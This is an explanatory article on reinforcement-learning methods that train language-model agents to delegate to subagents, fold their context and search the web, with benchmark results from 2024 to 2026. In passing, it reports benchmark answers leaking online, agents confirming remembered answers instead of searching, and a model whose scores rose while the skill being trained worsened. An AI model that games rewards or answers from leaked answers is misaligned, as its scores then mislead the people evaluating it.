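# Language models trained by reinforcement learning to delegate to subagents, 2024 to 2026

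## What does it mean for a language model to learn to delegate?

A language model delegates when it passes part of its task to another running instance of a model, which works on it separately and returns a result. The orchestrator is the instance that holds the user's task and decides what to hand over. A subagent is an instance that the orchestrator starts, with its own context, and a subcall is any call from one instance to another. Programmers can write subcalls into ordinary software or prompt a model to make them. Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to make subcalls, so that the model's weights, rather than a programmer's code, determine when to call and what to hand over.

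### Contexts, tools and harnesses

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Its context is everything it can read at a given step: the instructions, the task, its own earlier output, and any documents or tool results it has received. The context window is the maximum length of that context, in tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. *War and Peace* is roughly 750,000 tokens long. At rental prices for data-centre chips, each generated token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one, depending on the model.

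Quality also tends to fall as inputs grow. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable with longer inputs, even on simple tasks. The effect is now known as context rot. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the drop to length itself, because performance fell even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and the distractions were removed. For retrieval, Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, instead attributes the drop to competing text. Liu hid one fact in a long text and varied only the filler. With neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy at 0.96 or better up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler had the same form as the fact, and some of it gave a conflicting value for the same item, accuracy fell to between 0.11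 and 0.21.

Liu's main retrieval tests used one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu does not rule out a real effect of length on reasoning. The results in *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with such an effect. Across 30 models, plain recall held up fairly well as inputs grew, but performance on tracking a changing state and learning a pattern from many observations fell sharply, by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

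The working history of a long-running agent looks bad on either account. It is long and full of outdated file versions and near-duplicate search results, and the next step usually depends on knowing what has changed.

That history comes from tool use. A model cannot run a search or execute a program itself, so it writes structured text that names a tool and its arguments. A surrounding program, called the harness, reads this text, runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The harness also supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. A harness can be very small. The ones in the experiments by Belcak and colleagues offer a command line and accept one command at a time.

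A subcall can be implemented as a tool call. The orchestrator writes a description of a subtask, and the harness starts a second model instance, the subagent, with that description as its context. The harness then returns the subagent's final message as the tool result, so the orchestrator's history includes the answer but not the intermediate work. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that a subagent typically uses tens of thousands of tokens and returns 1,000 to 2,000. At that summary length, ten subagents that each read 40,000 tokens would add at most 20,000 tokens to the orchestrator's history, compared with 400,000 if all the reading took place in one shared history.

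*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives an example of how learning to delegate can help. A fine-tuned open model, in a harness that limited each agent to 8,000 tokens, scored below GPT-5.4 on the shorter documents in a long-document benchmark but matched it once the documents exceeded 40,000 tokens. At that length, mistakes made on the small pieces and in merging them still compounded.

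A fresh context also leaves out information, and it is unclear how much this matters. Belcak and colleagues report little or no loss of accuracy when a harness frequently compacts the history, replacing it with a summary. But *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a 1-million-token and a 200,000-token window on 42 tasks over twelve hours, with the same files and notes available outside the context. The larger window scored higher at every checkpoint, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. Because a fresh context helps only sometimes, a fixed rule to always delegate is not enough, and a model can instead learn when to delegate.

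### Learning from an outcome reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. One complete attempt, including all its tool calls and subcalls, is called a rollout. An outcome reward scores only the final result, for example 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 if it does not. This is attractive for training delegation because developers can score the answer without knowing the right way to divide the task.

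The algorithm that recurs in this field is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect, and then asks whether a rollout beat the estimate. GRPO drops the second model and compares rollouts with each other. For each question it samples a group of *G* rollouts, collects their rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and gives rollout *i* the advantage

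*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Every token the model wrote in that rollout receives the same *A*ᵢ. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Two terms limit how much the model changes. A clipping rule caps how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update, and a penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

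Suppose four rollouts on one research question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

| Rollout | What happened | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started a subagent that found nothing; the orchestrator then found the answer itself | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Started a subagent that found the key document; the orchestrator misread it | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Worked alone, wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
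| 4 | Worked alone, right answer | 1 | +1 |

Training makes the useless decision to start a subagent in rollout 1 more likely and the good one in rollout 2 less likely. Both changes follow from the algorithm's formula. When the algorithm works, it does so by averaging over many samples. If delegating raises the chance of a right answer, rollouts that delegate will appear more often among the successes, and over thousands of groups the updates will add up to favor delegation. A call that makes no difference should appear about equally often among successes and failures, so its updates should roughly cancel. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods, because the advantage only has meaning relative to the other answers in the group. When all the rollouts in a group get the same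 score, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes two reasons the averaging works less well with delegation. First, rollouts can be much longer. *DeepSeekMath* trained on answers of up to 1,024 tokens, 64 per question, whereas Moonshot AI reports up to 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 system. A single score for that many decisions carries very little information about any one of them. Second, a rollout in which the orchestrator started a subagent doesn't show what would have happened without it. Developers can't tell from the data whether the subagent helped unless they have comparable attempts that went the other way from the same point, or make some further assumption. They have responded by adding reward terms for parallel work,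 as in Kimi K2.5, and by using methods that divide credit more finely than one score per rollout.

### Four origins of delegation

Two systems can produce the same log, in which an orchestrator delegates to five subagents, even though they acquired that behaviour in entirely different ways.

The simplest way to divide a task among model calls is with fixed code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, uses "workflow" for systems in which predefined code paths direct the models. For example, a programmer might decide that one call writes an outline, a second checks it and a third writes the text. The model carries out each step but doesn't determine how many there are.

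When a model is prompted to delegate, it makes some of the decisions itself. In what Anthropic calls the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model breaks up the task according to the input, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. This behaviour depends on the model's general abilities and an instruction, so it can change as soon as the wording does. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an instruction affects when models compact their own history, which is a similar kind of decision to delegating. The researchers gave four models commands for compacting and told them to consider it only once the context was 85% full. When the researchers removed that instruction, without changing any weights, Kimi K3 first compacted at 29% of a 128,000-token budget instead of about 84%, and Claude Opus 5.5 went from almost never compacting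 to doing so regularly and early.

Imitation does change the weights, because developers train the model to predict the next token in traces recorded from people or a stronger model. If the traces contain subcalls, the model will learn to make subcalls in similar places. It copies the habits of whoever produced the traces, including wasted calls, because the training uses no reward.

The remaining origin is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out calls and those that lead to higher scores become more likely. It is often used in addition to the others. The *DeepSeekMath* model first imitated 776,000 worked solutions, which brought it to 46.8% on a standard mathematics test, and training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then raised it to 51.7%. Reinforcement learning added only 4.9 points of that score, and credit for a model's ability to delegate also has to be divided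 between its origins. Some hand-written code always remains too. As Zhang points out, a model in a harness can only issue the actions that the harness offers, so even a well-trained orchestrator starts subagents through a command that an engineer defined.

The minimum evidence that a system learned to delegate through reinforcement learning is an account of training in which the orchestrator could choose to call subagents and the reward updated its own weights. Stronger evidence would be a comparison of the same model before and after that training, in the same harness with the same prompt, together with a record of how its calls changed during training. If the model was first trained by imitation, the baseline should be the imitation-only version.

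Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, come close to this standard. They used GRPO to train one open model on short tasks, both on its own and inside several harnesses. Throughout training, they also measured its reward on versions of the tasks 2 to 64 times longer. One harness was a recursive language model (RLM), which stores the prompt as a variable in a code environment. The model writes code there that can call models on parts of the prompt. In the RLM, they updated only the orchestrator's side and gave no extra reward for delegating. Reward on the long tasks rose along with reward on the short ones in the RLM, but not for the model on its own.

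Rising scores alone would not prove much about delegation, because the model might just have become better at writing code. A nearly identical harness without subcalls provides a more useful comparison. It also did well on tasks that a program can solve, but the version with subcalls did better on tasks that needed many small judgements about meaning.

In Zhang's survey, which runs to 4 May 2026, Kimi K2.5 is the only industrial system whose maker explicitly discloses training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run agents in parallel. Either company may well have trained for coordination, but their public documents don't establish whether they did. Devoto and colleagues lack the same information about training when interpreting their own results. GPT-6.1 Sol made the best use of their compaction commands, and Codex has a similar experimental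 feature, but they call a link through training a conjecture.

### The decisions a model can learn

Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which subagent to give the task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. When all the subagents are copies of one model, the choice among them matters less and the number of them matters more.

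The table above shows the decision of when to call a subagent. That decision includes choosing not to call one, which leaves nothing in the record to reward. The number of subagents called determines most of the cost and how much time the system can save by working in parallel. Each subagent starts with a fresh context, so if the orchestrator leaves a constraint out of the task description, the subagent has no other way to know about it. Combining the answers takes judgment because the reports may overlap or contradict each other, and the orchestrator often sees only summaries.

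Zhang found no method among the 84 surveyed works that explicitly trains a model to decide when to stop. The systems in those works stop when an outside check passes or they reach a step limit. Where the model chooses when to write its final answer, an outcome reward has some indirect effect on that choice, but it doesn't penalize continuing too long unless the developers add a penalty.

### From 2024 to late 2026

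*DeepSeekMath* appeared in February 2024 and OpenAI's Deep Research in February 2025. Context-Folding, AgentFold and the first recursive language models followed later in 2025. Kimi K2.5, with up to 100 subagents, and WideSeek-R1 came out in early 2026, and Kimi K2.6, with up to 300, had been released by the start of May. Recursive Agent Optimization also appeared in 2026. *Trained Agentic Context Management* appeared in October of that year, and RLM-27B, by Zhang and colleagues, in November.

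## How did deep-research agents learn to search without a written workflow?

The first widely used agents to learn their search behaviour from rewards were research assistants. OpenAI added one, called deep research, to ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. Given a question, it browsed the web for 5 to 30 minutes and returned a report that cited its sources. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes the training as end to end. In such training, a single model plans, searches, reads and writes, and reinforcement learning adjusts it using complete attempts at the task, so no programmer has to specify the order of the searches.

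OpenAI's deep research model was an early version of its reasoning model o3, with a browser and a Python tool for calculations and graphs. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some training tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and had a grading rubric. A second model reasoned in writing about each response and graded it against the answer or the rubric. As OpenAI describes it, the grade applied to the response, not to the individual searches.

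On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, deep research scored 26.6% in 2025, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier o1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because deep research had a newer underlying model than o1 as well as browsing and Python. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists a higher score of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools.

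Moonshot AI, which later built Kimi K2.5, released Kimi-Researcher on 20 June 2025. The agent had a text browser, a tool for running code and a search tool that could run queries in parallel. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports an average of 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 web addresses per task. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than OpenAI's comparison because it follows one model through training.

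Moonshot objected to hand-written workflows because they depend on particular model versions and need manual updates whenever the model or its environment changes. It also objected to imitation, because good demonstrations are hard to produce for long tasks on a changing web. OpenAI's team had a similar view. In *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a Sequoia Capital interview with the product's leads, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, one guest predicted that reinforcement learning on top of existing models would probably be critical to building the most powerful agents.

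Moonshot used an outcome reward with a discount for long runs. If a correct run has *T* steps and earns the reward *r*, step *i* receives

*r* × γ^(*T* − *i*), where γ is between 0 and 1.

The last step of a correct run gets the full reward, and earlier steps get less the further they are from the end. For example, if γ is 0.95 and the reward is 1, the first step of a 10-step run gets 0.63 and the first step of a 30-step run gets 0.23. Moonshot trained mainly with REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than GRPO and strengthens each action in proportion to the reward assigned to it.

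### From a correct answer to a search habit

It isn't obvious how a score for the final answer could teach a model to write a better search query. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) includes a useful example from the training questions for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba. The question asks which regiment the army exchanged for another in the 1930s. Instead of naming the other regiment, it describes a former commander of that regiment, who governed a territory in western North America and whose report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin. The answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment.

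Suppose a model makes eight attempts at this question. In some, it pastes the whole question into the search engine, gets nothing useful, and tries again with slightly different wording. In others, it searches only for the coin, which leads to the officer and then to the regiment. More of these attempts end with the right answer, so training raises the probability of the narrower query. The model wrote that query right after reading a page of useless results, so it becomes more likely to respond to useless results by searching for one distinctive clue. Over thousands of questions on different subjects, the details average out and the model keeps the general habit.

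Cross-checking can develop in the same way, but only if the model's first answer is often wrong and a second page would expose the error. Attempts that open the second page then receive more reward. A check that never changes the answer adds no reward. A reward for a short correct answer also gives full credit for a lucky guess, and it doesn't require the second source to be independent of the first.

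The agent stops by writing its answer instead of making another tool call. Suppose its current answer has a probability *p* of being right, and one more step would raise that to *q*. A plain reward of 0 or 1 has no penalty for continuing too long, so another step is worth taking whenever *q* is greater than *p*, however small the gain, until the agent reaches some limit. Moonshot's rule adds a penalty through the discount γ. The current decision earns *p* on average if the agent stops and γ*q* if it takes one more step. With γ at 0.95 and *p* at 0.60, the extra step has to raise the chance of success above 0.63. Once *p* exceeds 0.95, no further step is worth taking. The model never does this calculation, but the training updates push it towards stopping when another step would add too little.

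The Tongyi team also found that the context limit affects how long an agent works. They trained three versions with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, using questions chosen to suit the largest. During training, responses grew longer with the 64,000-token limit, stayed about the same length with 48,000 and became shorter with 32,000. The team's explanation is that long attempts under the smallest limit tended to receive no reward, so the model had to find shorter solutions. The 32,000-token version also received the lowest reward of the three, so some of the work it dropped was probably useful.

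### What the developers observed

OpenAI says its model learned to plan a series of steps, backtrack, and react to what it found. A graph in its launch post shows the pass rate on expert-level tasks rising with the maximum number of tool calls. This is good evidence that the agent used the additional browsing, but it doesn't show how often the agent backtracked or whether it did so less before training. OpenAI also said the agent could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey its uncertainty, which are weaknesses in skills that cross-checking and stopping depend on.

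Moonshot made more specific claims. *Kimi首个Agent开启小范围灰度测试 性能超OpenAI、Gemini* (Li, 2025), a Chinese news report on the launch, relays the company's claim that Kimi-Researcher had no preset process and taught itself how to weigh conflicting information, when to switch tools and what to keep. ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher* summarises the two examples that Moonshot highlighted, one in which the agent resolved a conflict between sources and another in which it ran extra searches to verify the answer to a question that looked easy.

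Developers can pick examples like these from thousands of runs. The rise from 8.6% to 26.9% shows that the training worked, but not how much of the gain came from verification rather than, say, better use of the code tool.

### An agent whose training is open to inspection

Outsiders can examine Tongyi DeepResearch more closely, because Alibaba released the model and its framework and described each stage of training. The model has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. Its tools are web search, page visits, Python, Google Scholar and a file reader. In the team's tests, it could make at most 128 tool calls per question. It follows the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. The team chose this simple loop because it believed that elaborate hand-designed structures become obsolete as models improve.

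The reinforcement stage uses a variant of GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The team removes questions that the model always or never gets right and adds new ones as the model improves. To keep training stable, the team also excludes some failed attempts from the updates, including ones that ran past a length limit without giving an answer.

But the model has already learned a good deal about how to search before this stage begins. It first trains on large amounts of synthetic agent data, in which other models break questions down and predict the first action. It then learns to imitate complete research traces from strong open models, filtered for quality. More than 20% of those examples are longer than 32,000 tokens and contain over ten tool calls. The model also uses several sources partly because its system prompt calls for "thorough, multi-source investigations".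 After reinforcement learning, the team averages the weights of several model variants to produce the final model. Its benchmark scores therefore reflect the combined effect of training, prompting and weight averaging, and there is no good reason to attribute its search habits to the reward alone.

The system's parallel option, Heavy Mode, is the part that looks most like delegation. Several agents research the same question independently, and a synthesis model reads their final reports and writes one answer. The Tongyi team added this mode by hand for use at test time. No orchestrator decides whether to start the agents or divides the question among them.

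Heavy Mode raised the score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, from 43.4% to 58.3%. When the team ran the ordinary agent three times per question, at least one run was right for 59.6% of questions. Making repeated attempts and choosing well among them could therefore explain the whole gain, without any division of labour.

*Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* follows the same pattern with an agent called ASearcher. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 58.1 on GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions for assistants. The score rose to 71.8 when the researchers added a summary tool and combined the answers from 16 parallel runs, neither of which they had used in training.

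### What BrowseComp and WideSearch measure

BrowseComp contains 1,266 hard questions with short answers that are easy to verify. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human writers produced the questions, and the benchmark's creators confirmed that existing models, including an early version of deep research, couldn't solve them. Such questions suit an outcome reward well because a grader only needs to compare a few words.

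Scores have risen quickly. The 2025 figures below come from the Tongyi team's comparison, and the later ones from OpenAI and from Steel.dev's leaderboard.

| System | Reported | Setting | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 2025 | one agent | 43.4% |
| OpenAI deep research | 2025 | standard product | 51.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | one agent | 88.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | several agents | 93.3% |
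| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | one agent | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | four parallel agents | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | one agent | 91.5% |
| AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters | September 2026 | up to 1,500 turns | 84.0% |

Differences of a point or two between top scores don't mean much. OpenRouter ran the benchmark in August 2026 with several search providers and budgets, and its best result, 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, had a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. Some answers have also leaked onto the public web, as Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains.

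A high score may not reflect much searching. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* covers a 2026 study by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu. They took search tools away from eleven models, and one, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions. When they restored the tools but removed every supporting document from the search index, its score fell to 8.0%, apparently because it abandoned correct answers it couldn't confirm. More than half of the agents' queries came from their own reasoning rather than from anything they had found. An outcome reward can't discourage this kind of cross-checking, because a model gets the same reward for confirming an answer it remembers as for discovering one.

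*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a different skill, collecting many facts without a mistake. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent has to fill in a table from the web. One task asks for the minimum grades for admission to civil engineering master's programmes at 16 universities. Another asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, which takes 533 rows of five columns. Each fact is easy to find, but the agent fails the task if it gets one wrong, leaves one out or adds one that doesn't belong. If an agent got each of the 2,665 cells in the concert table right 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete the table perfectly in only about 7% of attempts.

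In 2025 the best system completed 5.1% of the tasks, and people working alone managed 20%. With enough retries, agents' scores on individual items approached 80%. Wong and colleagues traced many failures to incomplete plans and to agents that didn't try again after a failed search. They suggested having several agents search in parallel. The rows of such a table are mostly independent, so the work is much easier to divide than a BrowseComp question, where each clue may depend on the one before.

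### One thread of work

The early agents had little chance to learn that kind of division, because the tools that OpenAI, Moonshot and Alibaba described don't include a command for starting another copy of the agent. The agents learned when to call a tool, and any parallel work happened within a single step. According to Kimi's help page, a Kimi-Researcher task averages 74 search keywords over 23 steps, or about three per step. Tongyi's search tool also accepts a list of queries.

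Tongyi's page-visit tool is a borderline case of delegation. The agent gives it an address and a goal, and receives a summary of the page. A language model probably writes that summary, which would technically make the visit a subcall. But an engineer decided that every visit would work this way, and the agent learned only which pages to open and what to ask about them.

*Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot, 2026) reports that most agentic models still made their tool calls one after another, so running time grew in proportion to the number of steps. Moonshot also found that a single research agent with no way to manage its memory could overflow its context within ten iterations.

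## How does a model learn to shorten its own working history?

An agent that has filled its context must remove some text to continue. A harness can drop the oldest steps or compact the history into a summary, but it usually does this when the context is nearly full, which may be in the middle of a piece of work. Context folding lets the model pick a better moment. The model does a subtask in a side branch and then keeps only a short result in its main history. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to do this.

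### Branch and return

The model gets two tools, branch and return. The branch tool takes a label of three to five words and a prompt describing the subtask. After calling it, the model works on the subtask with the whole main thread in its context, and can search, read pages or run code. When it finishes, it calls the return tool with a message about the outcome. The harness then deletes the branch's steps from the context and adds the message to the main thread. The main history therefore contains the task, the model's planning, the calls that opened branches and the messages that came back.

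Sun and colleagues reserved the main thread for planning and discouraged heavy tool use there. To keep the structure simple, they also stopped branches from opening further branches.

Suppose a main thread of 8,000 tokens opens four branches in turn. Each branch is 20,000 tokens long and returns 300.

| Point in the task | Active context | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first branch | 8,000 | 8,000 |
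| End of branch 1 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| After branch 1 returns | 8,300 | 28,300 |
| End of branch 4 | 28,900 | 88,900 |
| After branch 4 returns | 9,200 | 89,200 |

The active context peaks near 29,000 tokens, although the full history reaches about 89,000. The model still generates or reads all 80,000 tokens of branch text, but folding reduces the computation needed for attention, in which the model compares each token with every earlier token in its context. In this example, folding removes about 60% of those comparisons. The harness can also reuse its stored computation for the main thread each time a branch closes, because that text hasn't changed.

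### How FoldGRPO trains the model

The training algorithm, FoldGRPO, changes GRPO in two ways. First, it calculates each token's probability from the folded history, which is the text the model had in its context when it wrote the token. GRPO compares this probability under the current model with the probability under the earlier copy that produced the rollout. For a token in the third branch of the example, the folded history contains the main thread, the first two returned messages and the third branch so far, but not the 40,000 tokens of earlier branch text. The loss covers everything the model wrote in the main thread and the branches, but not the tool results.

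Sun and colleagues also changed the reward, after finding that an outcome reward of 0 or 1 was not enough to teach folding. The model did heavy reading in the main thread until it ran out of room. When it did open a branch, it often finished the subtask and started the next one without returning to the main thread. They added three penalties, which apply to particular tokens.

| Penalty | When it applies | Size | Behaviour it discourages |
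|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded tokens | The main thread exceeds half the context limit | −1 on all main-thread tokens, except in turns that open a branch | Doing token-heavy work outside a branch |
| Out of scope | A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, judges that a branch went beyond its subtask | −0.2 on all tokens in the branch | Staying in a branch to do other work |
| Failure | A tool call fails | −1 on the tokens in that turn | Making broken calls |

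If *R* is a rollout's final reward and *Q* is the penalty on a token, the token's advantage is

*A* = (clip(*R* + *Q*, 0, 1) − mean of the group's *R*) / standard deviation of the group's *R*,

where the clip keeps the sum between 0 and 1. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A token in a successful rollout normally gets +1. If the main thread grew too long, its tokens get −1, just as if the rollout had failed, while the turns that opened branches keep their +1. Tokens in a branch that strayed from its subtask get +0.6. In a failed rollout every token gets −1 whatever the penalties, because the clip stops the sum from going below 0. The penalties therefore work only by taking credit away from successes.

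None of them scores the returned message. If a branch finds the key fact but leaves it out of its report, the only correction comes from the score on the final answer.

### What folding added

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model with 36 billion parameters, on web research and software repair. For research, they trained on 680 questions and tested on 150 from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. For software, they trained on 740 tasks from other collections and tested on the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported problems in real code. The folding agent had an active context of 32,768 tokens and up to ten branches. The baselines used the same model, data and training settings. Each cell shows the score before and after reinforcement learning.

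| Agent | Active context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its whole history | 32,768 | 28.6% → 44.6% | 43.6% → 48.0% |
| Keeps its whole history | 327,680 | 47.8% → 54.0% | 55.2% → 57.4% |
| Summarises when full | 32,768 | 38.6% → 52.7% | 48.8% → 55.0% |
| Folds, trained with GRPO | 32,768 | 42.0% → 56.7% | 49.2% → 56.4% |
| Folds, trained with FoldGRPO | 32,768 | 42.0% → 62.0% | 49.2% → 58.0% |

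After training, the folding agent beat the long-context agent on research and matched it on software, with a tenth of the active context. But much of the improvement had little to do with folding. An outcome reward alone added 14.7 points to the folding agent's research score, and it added 16.0 to the agent with the same context limit and no folding at all. Both had probably become better at searching. The penalties added another 5.3 points on research and 1.6 on software, which is eight more correct answers on each benchmark. (The paper's text puts the research figure at 7.7 points, but its results table gives 5.3.)

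The prompt also strongly affected results. The untrained long-context agent scored 47.8% with a long research prompt that the team adapted from Claude's, and about 8% with the benchmark's default prompt.

The agent's behaviour on BrowseComp-Plus is better evidence that it learned to fold.

| Training | Finished within the limit | Main-thread tokens | Branches that stayed on task | Branches per question |
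|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 12,195 | 77.4% | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 73.8% | 22,285 | 76.2% | 3.9 |
| FoldGRPO | 93.5% | 7,752 | 89.5% | 5.0 |

With the outcome reward alone, the model gave more correct answers but got worse at managing its context. Its main thread almost doubled in length, and fewer attempts finished. So a model's scores can rise while it gets worse at the skill the training was supposed to teach. Main threads were short under FoldGRPO partly because the developers penalised long ones directly.

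The trained agent adapted how often it branched. Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 easy questions into one task and removed the limit on branches. The agent used an average of 32.6 branches on the largest tasks, although it had never used more than ten during training.

### When the model writes its own input

A search agent reads pages that other people wrote, but after it summarises its history, it works from text that it wrote itself. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that ordinary reinforcement learning handles this badly. If an update makes the summaries slightly worse, later steps start from poorer information and fail more often, and the next update penalises actions that might have worked with a good summary. That update also changes the summaries, and the cycle can repeat until training collapses. Another problem is that if summaries make up 10% of the tokens,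 they get roughly 10% of the training signal, even though one bad summary can spoil everything after it.

Any agent affects what it sees next, because its query determines which pages come back, and policy-gradient methods allow for that. Shao and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that standard training assumes observations that don't depend on the model. Summarizing is still unusually risky, because a summary affects every later step and the agent may have no way to recover what was left out.

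FoldAct calculates separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens, so the summaries' share of the training signal no longer depends on their length. A summary receives a reward of 0.2 if the agent used it and the task succeeded, and a penalty of 0.2 if the agent wrote it before it had any information to summarise. The bonus is crude, because a poor summary in a lucky run receives the same reward as a good one.

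FoldAct also has a consistency loss. During a rollout, the agent acts on its shortened context while the trainer saves the full history. The loss penalises the difference between how likely the model was to write its tokens with the shortened context and how likely it would have been to write them with the full history. To reduce computation, FoldAct trains on a random half of the turns.

The consistency loss clearly stabilised training. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model began to produce long, repetitive text after step 50, and the run collapsed at step 173. The loss had a mixed effect on accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, it raised exact matches from 26.7% to 29.5%. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known facts, the score was 29.0% with the loss and 29.2% without it. The loss also lengthened each training step from about 98 seconds to about 934,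 though training on the full history at every turn took about 4,850. The model learned to summarise partly by imitation, because before reinforcement learning it was trained on examples with summaries from a larger model.

### Learning to summarise without branches

Most other methods use a fixed rule to decide when to shorten the history, so the model learns only what to keep or how to work from what remains. In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a long document in pieces of 5,000 tokens. It overwrites a memory of 1,024 tokens after each piece and answers from the memory alone at the end. Every step in the rollout receives the same reward, which depends on the final answer. After training on documents of about 60,000 tokens, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.5% on questions about 7,000-token documents and 71.1% at 3.5 million tokens, which took about 700 memory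 updates. A similar model with a nominal window of 1 million tokens scored 0% at 896,000. A small memory suits these questions because they need only a few facts from documents that are mostly filler, but an agent repairing software has to keep track of many more things at once.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, separated the summariser from the agent. They trained the summariser to imitate more than 9,000 examples from a stronger model, and used reinforcement learning only on the agent that read the summaries. They chose a fixed trigger for summarising because they thought current agents often couldn't decide when to do it.

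On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, adding summaries without any training barely changed a 30-billion-parameter agent's score, from 23.9% to 24.1%. With summaries at test time, the agent scored 29.3% after ordinary GRPO training without them and 33.3% after training with them, so an agent can learn to make better use of summaries that another model wrote. On the English version, a stronger summariser helped about as much as training. The untrained agent scored 18.8% with summaries from GPT-OSS-120B, while the trained agent scored 18.3% with the usual summariser.

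Wu and colleagues also trained an agent to follow MEM1, an earlier method that condenses the history at every step. This agent did slightly better than the ReSum agent on BrowseComp, at 19.5%, but used nearly three times as many tokens. On GAIA it scored 35.7%, against 48.5% for the ReSum agent.

AgentFold gives the model more control. *ACM* (2026) describes the agent as collapsing consecutive past turns into a record of what it explored, what it concluded and what remains open. According to Shao and colleagues, AgentFold learned this by imitation, so its folding strategy didn't come from reward.

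### Better training signals in 2026

Later work trained the summariser and the agent together. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the summary matters by keeping one coding agent fixed and changing only the model that summarised its history. The agent's score on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

CompactionRL trains one model both to do the task and to summarize its own working history, with a single reward for the finished task. Compaction splits a rollout into segments, and a simple implementation would place the final reward at the end of each one. An early summary would then be credited as if it had led directly to success. CompactionRL reduces that credit according to how many tokens the model wrote afterwards. It also uses PPO instead of GRPO, so different parts of a rollout can get different credit.

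The most useful comparison is with a version that practised on compacted histories but whose summary tokens didn't count towards the loss.

| GLM-4.5-Air, with compaction on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained, summary tokens excluded | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Trained, summary tokens included | 66.4% | 26.2% |

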